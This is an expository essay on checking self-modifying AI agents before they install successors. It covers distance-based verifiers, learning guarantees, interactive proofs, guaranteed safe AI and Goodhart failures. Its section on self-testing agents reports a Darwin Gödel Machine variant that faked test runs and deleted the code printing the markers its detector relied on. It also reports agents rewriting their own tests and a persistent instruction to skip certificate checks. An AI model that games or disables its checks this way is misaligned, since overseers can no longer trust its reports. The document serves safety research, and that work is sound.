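Suppose a classifier gives each change a score. Unsafe changes score 0 on average and safe ones score 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. To limit its total risk to 1 over a million changes, the classifier can accept only one unsafe change in a million, so its threshold must be at least 4.75. It would then accept only about 87 of every million safe changes. A verifier that recognises half of all safe changes and never accepts an unsafe one would accept 500,000.

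For an endless series, Scrivens uses a standard inequality,

$$t_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta < 1$ depend on how much the two groups overlap. In the example $\beta$ can be 2/3. If $\delta_n$ falls as $1/n^2$, then $t_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^{4/3}$, and those terms have a finite sum. The classifier therefore accepts only finitely many safe changes.

Scrivens proves this result only for error rates that fall at least as fast as some power $1/n^p$ with $p>1$, and concedes that it may not hold for slower schedules. It fails for the classifier in the example when $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$. The total risk is then finite, but $t_n$ exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that grows roughly as $e^{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$. That factor eventually outgrows $\ln^2 n$, so the sum of the $t_n$ is infinite. Both conditions therefore hold, although safe changes get through very slowly.

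The theorem also assumes that the classifier's evidence never completely separates safe changes from unsafe ones, so any set of scores that covers some safe changes also covers some unsafe ones. This makes it unsurprising that any rule that accepts safe changes also risks accepting unsafe ones. Scrivens's verifier succeeds because it uses different evidence.

That evidence is the distance between the old parameters and the new ones. Suppose a controller steers a vehicle and never comes within a distance $m$ of an obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. Suppose also that moving its parameters by a distance $x$ shifts its path by at most $Lx$. The check accepts a change exactly when

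$$x < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then shifts by less than $m$, so the vehicle still hits nothing. In a test on a controller with 240 parameters, $L$ was 13.75 and $r$ was 0.0208. All 200 changes that Scrivens sampled within this radius were safe.

A classifier given the same distance as input could learn the same rule. The important distinction is therefore whether the evidence provably separates safe changes from unsafe ones.

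Accepting infinitely many changes does not guarantee unlimited improvement. If the centre of the ball stays fixed, every accepted successor lies within $r$ of the original program. To go further, the agent has to establish the margin of a new program and draw a new ball around it. If it reasons only from the old margin, each move uses up part of that margin.

### What "safe" meant for GPT-2

Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The changes affected 147,456 added parameters. The check accepted 35.2 per cent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones.

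Scrivens counted a changed model as safe if its *perplexity* stayed below 32.6, twice the trained model's 16.3 on held-out text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, roughly as the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between. This is a very limited meaning of "safe", because a model could pass the test and still give dangerous answers to a few rare questions, which would barely affect its perplexity.

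The guarantee also depends on the constant $L$, which Scrivens estimated at 0.168 by moving the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. With a margin of 16.31, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector, which was 2.53. So the cap, not the bound, determined which changes the check accepted.

The test results also cast doubt on the estimate of $L$. Of 100 changes outside the ball, 8 were unsafe. If $L$ were 0.168, a change would have to be at least 97 away to raise the perplexity enough to be unsafe, which is more than 38 times the radius of the ball. Scrivens reports only that all eight were more than 1.5 times the radius away. If any of them was within 38 times the radius, the estimate was too low.

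The figure of 35.2 per cent depends on how many test cases Scrivens chose from inside and outside the ball. All 50 changes inside it were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it, so the ball contained 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35.2 per cent. If Scrivens had tested 1,000 changes outside the ball and the same proportion had been safe, the figure would have been about 5 per cent. The 50 safe results are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent inside the ball.

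A constant calculated from the network's weights can replace the estimate. For GPT-2 this gives a radius of only 0.00018 per layer, which Scrivens equates to about 3.5 training steps. Even this radius looks too large, because it leaves out how much later layers can amplify a change, a factor that Scrivens's derivation includes. For all four networks in Scrivens's comparison, the radius is just 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by the layer's own constant.

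The method is most convincing for the small controller, where safety has a geometric definition. For language models, researchers still need to find a proven constant that allows useful changes and a measurable quantity that captures more of what people mean by safe.

### Preserving the ability to learn

A successor that is safe now may later lose the ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when an agent keeps its learning guarantees after modifying itself.

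In learning theory, a standard measure of a model family's flexibility is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. If a family can reproduce any labels on its training data, a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a real pattern, so the fit gives no guarantee about new data.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a learning guarantee that holds for any source of data if and only if the VC dimension of every model family it can reach stays within one fixed limit. If its utility function rewards flexibility even slightly, it can keep making changes it can prove are improvements until it can no longer learn tasks it could learn at the start.

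The proposed remedy is a check with two conditions. The new model must belong to a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance, and its error on a validation set must be at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$ lower than the current model's. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between measured and true error for every model in the family, and $\tau$ is the improvement the agent wants to guarantee.

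Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.01$, and the measured error falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The old model's true error was at least 0.28 and the new one's is at most 0.27, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.01, which equals $\tau$. The agent can keep reusing the same validation set because $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between measured and true error for every model in the family at once.

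This check is sound except for a small, fixed probability that the validation set is unrepresentative. But every accepted change lowers the true error by at least 0.01, and an error rate can't fall below zero. The agent can therefore make at most 100 changes before it has to stop or lower its thresholds. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as much validation data. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the check accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without the limit kept changing and did worse on new data.

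It is less clear that crossing the boundary harms real neural networks. Large networks often predict new data well even though they are flexible enough to memorise their training data, so a network can lose a guarantee that covers every possible source of data and still learn. For a network with 124 million parameters, the usual bound on VC dimension is in the billions, and the validation set would have to be even larger. The guarantee also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, but an agent's actions often change what it observes. The check protects only the agent's accuracy, so a change that passes it could still alter the agent's goal.

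### Better search or wider permissions

A new version of an agent may solve more problems because it searches better or because it can now do things its predecessor could not. The difference matters because better search leaves the old limits in place. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these two causes in an experiment on program repair.

The programs are trees of logic gates. Each tree reads 4 or 8 inputs, combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to a single gate at the top. Every gate starts as AND, and the repair agent may change gates to OR or XOR to match a target table of outputs. It could change only the gates in the bottom row under the old permissions, but may change any gate under the new ones.

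Lu compared two ways of searching. One tries candidates in a fixed order. The other uses the same order but remembers every input on which an earlier candidate failed, and skips candidates that would fail there too. The 36,864 paired runs covered every reachable target, in 16 different orders:

| Inputs | Gates the agent may change | Targets it can reach | Average checks, plain search | Average checks, with feedback |
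|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bottom row | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Bottom row | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

Feedback cuts the number of checks by a factor of more than 100 in the last row, but both methods reach the same targets. Only the wider permissions make new targets reachable, and they also make the search longer.

Lu proves that no search method could have reached one of the new targets under the old permissions. The target's output is 1 if all the inputs in the left half are 1, or all those in the right half are. It is therefore 1 when the left inputs are all 1 and the right inputs are all 0. AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when both their inputs are 0, so the right half of the tree produces 0 whatever gates it contains. The top gate is still AND under the old permissions, so the tree outputs 0 instead of 1.

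An agent that limits what its successors may do can use this kind of argument instead of predicting how well they will search. The benchmark score alone wouldn't help, because either explanation could account for a higher score. The experiment involved no neural network, and the gate language is so small that Lu could list every program. Saying exactly what an agent's permissions allow is much harder when the agent has internet access and a general-purpose programming language.

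Lu also considers checks that sometimes give the wrong verdict. If a check is right at least two-thirds of the time on every case and its errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 runs is wrong less than 0.4 per cent of the time. Running the same language model as the check 101 times doesn't achieve this, since it may make the same mistake each time.

### Agents that test their own rewrites

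Self-modifying agents built so far mostly rely on tests. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. This coding agent uses a language model to rewrite its own code. The original Gödel machine required a proof before each rewrite, but this one runs each new version on programming problems and keeps working versions in an archive, where it selects parents for later versions. Its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

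Part of the gain came from the agent becoming better at rewriting itself. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which progress soon tapered off when the original agent made every change, but continued when improved agents modified themselves. They add that the same benchmark was used to select the changes and measure the gains, although the improvements carried over to a second benchmark.

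In the same project, an agent defeated its check. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had never run, so the developers built a detector that looked for markers the system printed whenever the agent really used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, which left the detector with nothing to report even though the agent was still inventing results. The detector was part of the trusted base, but the agent could edit the markers the detector relied on.

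A good score is also weak evidence about the next generation. In experiments with a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Luo and colleagues found that an agent's own benchmark score correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the quality of its self-modified descendants. A score that pooled the results of all its descendants correlated more strongly, at 0.63 to 0.78. This is a practical form of the second question in the chocolate problem, because how well a program does its task is a different property from how well it chooses successors. The pooled score is available only after the descendants exist, so it can't replace a check made in advance.

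Ordinary tests miss many changes in behaviour. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe a method that searches for small but revealing sets of tests. On one coding agent, these sets rejected 59.9 per cent of the revisions that changed its behaviour, while the tests that came with the code rejected 25.3 per cent. The sets found by the method also rejected 4 per cent of the revisions that left its behaviour unchanged. If they have a 59.9 per cent chance of catching each revision that changes behaviour, independently of the others, their chance of catching three out of three is only about 21 per cent.

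A change that passes the checks can persist in later versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. Some benchmark tasks involved websites whose security certificates no recognised authority had signed. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which helped it with those tasks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks too, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Thompson's compiler similarly passed on a flaw after its source had been removed.

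Stricter acceptance rules reduce such errors but reject more improvements. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated task in which one cautious statistical rule accepted none of the proposed updates, while a better-designed one accepted 31.6 per cent after 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, an agent that accepted every update learned more than an agent under either rule. Those runs don't show how strict a rule should be when one bad update may do permanent damage. In another simulated study, a robot agent that accepted every revision got worse within a few rounds, while a rule that made each new version compete with the current one raised the success rate from 51 to 67 per cent.

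### Verifiers that go stale

A more basic problem is that an agent can pass tests it wrote itself and still perform badly. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that learn to play video games by revising a program and their own tests of it. In all 35 combinations of model and game with valid results, the final program scored at least 0.70 on the agent's own tests. Yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than a random reference player, and six got the lowest possible score at Pong. Some agents found a good strategy but later edited it out, and revised their tests to match the new program's mistaken assumptions.

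The damage is greater if the agent saves a faulty verifier and keeps using it. Luo and colleagues describe a run of SEAR, a system in which a simulated robot explores by itself, where the agent saved a program for recognising success. The program classified 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong about 91 per cent of them. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two similar runs without the saved verifier reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens.

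A verifier that worked well at first can also fail as the agent improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites one that judged answers without having the correct solution. It rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. If the weak model were wrong half the time and the strong one a fifth of the time, the verifier would accept wrong answers in about 16 per cent of all cases for either model, so the better model would not reduce undetected errors. The rejection rates come from fixed collections of answers. According to the review, no one has yet measured how often a model in training learns to exploit such a verifier.

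Updating a verifier using its own judgements doesn't keep it reliable. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports an experiment on image generators that judge their own pictures. The judge's agreement with an outside panel fell as the generator changed. After each of several rounds of training, the researchers retrained the judge on new pictures it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the rounds.

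Sometimes a check fails because of an ordinary bug. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system for detecting faked medical images that decided whether to accept each change by comparing results with and without it. A five-character mistake made the two results tie every time, and the system accepted every proposal for a whole batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code and continued to report normal scores. In a separate failure, the system malfunctioned and scored near zero both with and without each new change, so the comparison could no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones. The developers then added a health check that treats the comparison as unreliable unless the system without the change still reproduces at least 70 per cent of the predictions known to be correct.

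These failures are more serious than the decline under a bounded score, because a learned verifier can become wrong even about what it is meant to measure, while the bounded score stayed accurate for what it counted. If the agent uses the same verifier for several purposes, the error spreads to each of them and looks like a correct result every time. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, lists four such purposes: choosing training data, ranking candidates, supplying rewards, and deciding whether an action may go ahead.

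The remedy is to check the agent against evidence it can't rewrite. *VeriFine* (2026) describes a system that compares its changing judge with a second judge, which scores a fixed set of tasks against human annotations. If the first judge's rewards keep rising while performance on the fixed tasks stalls, the system asks people to label some of the newest version's output and retrains the first judge on their answers. This keeps the first judge up to date only as long as people can tell which new outputs are wrong.

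## Successors more capable than the checker

A check that relies on people to spot bad output stops working once the agent is better at the task than they are. A check that demands proofs can last longer. What eventually goes wrong with it depends on how the successor is more capable:

| The successor's advantage | Effect on a sound check that demands proofs |
|---|---|
| More computation | The check stays sound, but may reject a good successor whose proof is too long to check |
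| A stronger logic | The check stays sound, but rejects successors whose proofs need axioms the checker lacks |
| A richer description of the world | The proofs are still valid, but the specification may no longer fit the world |
| Better search | The proofs are still valid, but the successor may find actions that meet the specification and defeat its purpose |

### Checking a stronger prover

A proof that was hard to find is not necessarily hard to check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people only have to understand the checker, not the proof or the system it is about. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) conclude in *Provably safe systems* that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

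An accepted proof guarantees its conclusion only if the axioms are true and the checker has no bugs, and a stronger prover may also be better at finding bugs. If one proof in a billion triggers a bug in the checker, mathematicians will probably never write such a proof, but a system rewarded for every accepted proof might find one. Using small checkers, and several independent ones, therefore becomes more important as provers improve.

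In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each. Many of the proofs have a Lean version, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that more will follow. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version may contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to accept a major result and that nobody outside OpenAI has yet confirmed the most famous claims. If a proof has a Lean version, a mathematician who could never have found it can still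 check it by running Lean; otherwise, someone has to follow the argument.

Someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, addresses this by stating open problems in Lean beforehand and asking a model to prove either the statement or its negation. The checker still verifies only the theorem as written. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs had no gaps. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, although OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Lean couldn't have detected this because none of the theorems included a claim of novelty.

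### Asking the prover questions

A checker can verify even more if it may ask questions. Suppose someone claims that two balls have different colours, and the checker is colour-blind. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

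This is an *interactive proof*. A similar method can verify calculations that the checker could never carry out. Suppose a rule for the greenhouse heating reads 100 yes-or-no signals, and the prover claims that it gives the right answer for all $2^{100}$ combinations. We can write the rule's failures as a polynomial $f(x_1,\dots,x_{100})$ that is 1 for each combination on which the rule fails and 0 for the others. To do this, replace "A and B" by $ab$ and "not A" by $1-a$. The claim is then that

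$$\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_{100}\in\{0,1\}} f(x_1,\dots,x_{100}) = 0.$$

Suppose each signal occurs at most three times in the formula, so that $f$ has degree at most 3 in each variable. The two sides calculate modulo a prime larger than $2^{100}$, such as $2^{127}-1$, and proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_1$ in one variable. It is supposed to be the sum of $f$ over all values of $x_2,\dots,x_{100}$, with $x_1$ left open. The checker confirms that $s_1(0)+s_1(1)=0$.
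2. The checker picks a random number $r_1$ and asks the prover to justify the value $s_1(r_1)$. The prover sends a polynomial $s_2$, which is supposed to be the sum with $x_1$ fixed at $r_1$ and $x_2$ left open. The checker confirms that $s_2(0)+s_2(1)=s_1(r_1)$.
3. They continue in this way until every variable has a random value. The checker then calculates $f(r_1,\dots,r_{100})$ itself and compares it with the prover's last value.

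If the total isn't 0, the correct $s_1$ would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so the false one almost certainly has the wrong value at $r_1$. The prover then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and this continues until the checker calculates the last value itself. The chance that the checker accepts a false total after all 100 rounds is at most $300/(2^{127}-1)$, or about 2 in $10^{36}$.

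The checker does a few hundred short calculations instead of testing about $10^{30}$ combinations. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that similar protocols exist for every question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomical amount of time. But the theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, and an honest prover may need an enormous amount. The prover must also be unable to predict the random numbers. The method doesn't get round Rice's theorem, which doesn't apply to a question with finitely many cases like this one.

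### Proofs the checker can't accept

Because of Löb's theorem, a checker can't establish that a logic stronger than its own is sound, so it has to reject proofs that use the extra axioms. Faster hardware doesn't solve this. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal verifier, whatever its computing power, can certify every policy-compliant system once the systems become complex enough. The argument builds on a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose a sound formal system could prove that some string has a complexity above a million characters. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and output the string. The program needs only the axioms, the rules and a search loop, which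 might take 5,000 characters. It would then output a string that can't be output by any program that short, which is a contradiction. So the system can't prove this about any string, although it is true of nearly all strings of two million characters.

The result still allows a checker to certify some complex programs. In the chocolate problem, the winner with two fixed parts is easy to certify no matter how complex its third part is.

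### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program's effects needs a description of the world as well as the code, and a more capable successor may describe the world differently. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Such a revision would show that some of the proof's premises were false, even though its reasoning was valid.

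Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of problem by making the premises explicit. Their proposal has three components, which we can illustrate with the greenhouse:

- A *world model* describes how actions affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about. For example, it gives a range of temperatures for each heater setting.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. For example, the plants must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of freezing tonight.
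- A *verifier* supplies a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier can check each output separately, so the AI can remain a black box. In principle, a weak but correct verifier can therefore supervise a much more capable planner. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing insufficient for such systems, and note that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

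"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades possible world models, specifications and verifiers. World models range from an opaque learned simulator to models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics, and specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. According to the paper, a strong guarantee needs a verifier that at least reports how much of the range of possibilities remains unchecked after a limited time.

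If the model used to check a plan is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. A more capable successor also makes $\varepsilon$ hard to estimate. Designers measure a model's errors in situations that have already come up, but a successor that searches more widely may choose actions for which the model is much less accurate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of learned models of this kind, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety.

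Tegmark and Omohundro extend the approach to hardware. They want powerful computers to run only programs that carry a proof that they comply with agreed rules, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers to act only after checking such a proof. Secure hardware would enforce these rules, and further rules would limit how anyone can change them, for instance by requiring a vote. This resembles the fixed approval routine for an agent's planners, except that people could replace the routine through a procedure the agent doesn't control.

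They expect most of the verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into code with proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research priority but notes that it reduces capability, because a system can't write down everything it has learned. For example, a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which she recognises her mother. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that verified software used in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A self-modifying agent has the same problem if the successors it can verify are much weaker than those it can't.

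### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern systems of symbols and can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

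Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also have to measure the body's initial state. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes.

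Harm is also hard to define formally. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone shows it out of context, so a specification that prohibits misinformation can't just require every statement and picture to be authentic.

A proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is even less able to find out whether a proof applies to it. A self-modifying agent that installs its own successor is in a better position because it knows which code it is installing, but it still has to rely on its hardware.

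### Replies and later developments

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrow properties of this kind. However, a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones, which a more capable system might design.

Agustin Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that advocates mostly expect to prove failure rates of zero. The proposal also allows proofs that the probability of harm is below some limit. This goal is more modest, but the objection about models still applies, because a bound on a probability also depends on the model.

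*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a model doesn't have to be exact if it includes everything that might happen, as in abstract interpretation. Suppose the greenhouse is at 20 °C, and under a certain plan the temperature can drift by at most half a degree an hour. We can then prove that it will stay between 5 and 35 °C for 30 hours, without an exact weather forecast or a description of every cell in the plants. After that, the agent has to measure the temperature and get a new proof.

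A wider margin of uncertainty shortens the guarantee. If the temperature could drift by 3 degrees an hour, the proof would cover only five hours. The reply suggests a design that makes short guarantees more useful. A capable controller runs the system, but the verifier only has to prove that a simpler backup controller could still return it to a safe state, which requires looking only a few steps ahead.

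The method is much harder to apply to people. If the greenhouse model allows visitors to do anything physically possible, one might smash the glass, so no plan is provably safe. If the model rules this out, it may be wrong. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology, and another called the claim that useful ones are feasible "risible". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, but someone has to choose a set large enough to cover what the person actually does and small enough to permit a proof. An AI that can manipulate people makes this harder, because it may cause behaviour outside the set.

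The reply also recommends monitoring the system and switching to a safer controller if observations contradict the model. One of the critics considers this pointless if there is a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. Monitoring helps in the greenhouse, where plants take hours to freeze, but not if the first mistake does irreversible damage.

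The largest effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI models had improved so fast that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. It moved that funding to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first focus is now cybersecurity.

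The original programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. She also describes one of Dickson's objections as an open problem: how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question and not a different one. These changes move the work towards software, where Dickson agrees that formal verification is useful, but they don't show that the full proposal is impossible.

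### A plan the scoring function was never meant to judge

Better search can defeat a specification even if the model of the world is accurate. Suppose the greenhouse agent gives a plan 10 points if the thermometer stays above 5 °C all night and subtracts the cost of fuel. Its old planner considers only heater and vent settings. The agent accepts a new planner with a proof that it always returns the highest-scoring plan on its list. The new planner can also consider moving equipment, so its list is longer:

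| Plan for a frosty night | Thermometer | Plants | Fuel cost | Score | Value to the grower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the greenhouse | Above 5 °C | Survive | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Close the vents and heat less | Above 5 °C | Survive | 1.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Put a warm lamp next to the thermometer | Above 5 °C | Die | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

The new planner chooses the lamp, as the proof guarantees. It also meets the weaker condition that its choice must score at least as high as the old planner's. The scoring function hasn't changed, and the model correctly predicts the thermometer reading. The designers assumed that the thermometer would show how warm the plants were, which was true of every plan the old planner could consider. Testing the scoring function on those plans would not have revealed a problem.

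Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The danger grows with the number of plans a planner considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is wrongly scored above every correctly scored plan, and such plans turn up at random. A planner that considers 1,000 plans has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, while a planner that considers a million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

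The agent could allow only plans that set the heater and vents. This would rule out the lamp, but it would also rule out covering the plants with fleece, which might protect them for almost nothing. The agent would then lose some of the benefit of having a better planner.

Another remedy is to score the predicted temperature of the plants instead of the thermometer reading. The lamp then scores −0.1. But a planner might now seal the vents and run an unvented gas heater, which keeps the plants warm while its fumes damage them. The designers can add air quality to the specification if they think of it before the planner finds this plan. A richer model doesn't determine what they should add, for the same reason that the old goal didn't determine how to translate it when the corridor gained a fifth cell.

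Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Suppose any plan that scores at least 7.5 is good enough. If 10,000 of a million plans meet that threshold, and 100 of those are like the lamp, a planner that picks an acceptable plan at random makes a bad choice only 1 per cent of the time. A planner that maximises the score almost certainly makes a bad choice. But a proof that the chosen plan scores at least 7.5 doesn't show how the planner chose it, and a planner that picked the cheapest acceptable plan would still use the lamp.

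### When an AI writes the specification

AI can help to write specifications, but this creates another way for them to go wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a language model had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean:

$$\text{if } 3^x = 5, \text{ then } 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The model declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the statement is trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it. Every specially trained translation model tested on the benchmark made changes of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

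In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent of the statements expressed what the original meant. Formal descriptions of software can have the same problem. When researchers asked Claude to model a program that keeps several computers in agreement, it largely reproduced a specification from the paper that introduced the general method. The result passed every formal check but had little to do with the actual program.

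The danger for a self-modifying agent is greatest when the system that proposes a successor also writes the specification. If that system is rewarded whenever a proof succeeds, it can gain as much by weakening the specification as by improving the successor. Review by a second language model helps only partly. In one study, language models reviewing program specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

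Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. She proposes tools that show these auditors unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the greenhouse, such a tool could show the grower the plan with the lamp before anyone installed the new planner. The grower would immediately see what was wrong with that plan, but might miss the problem in a plan that worked through a chemical process no person understood.
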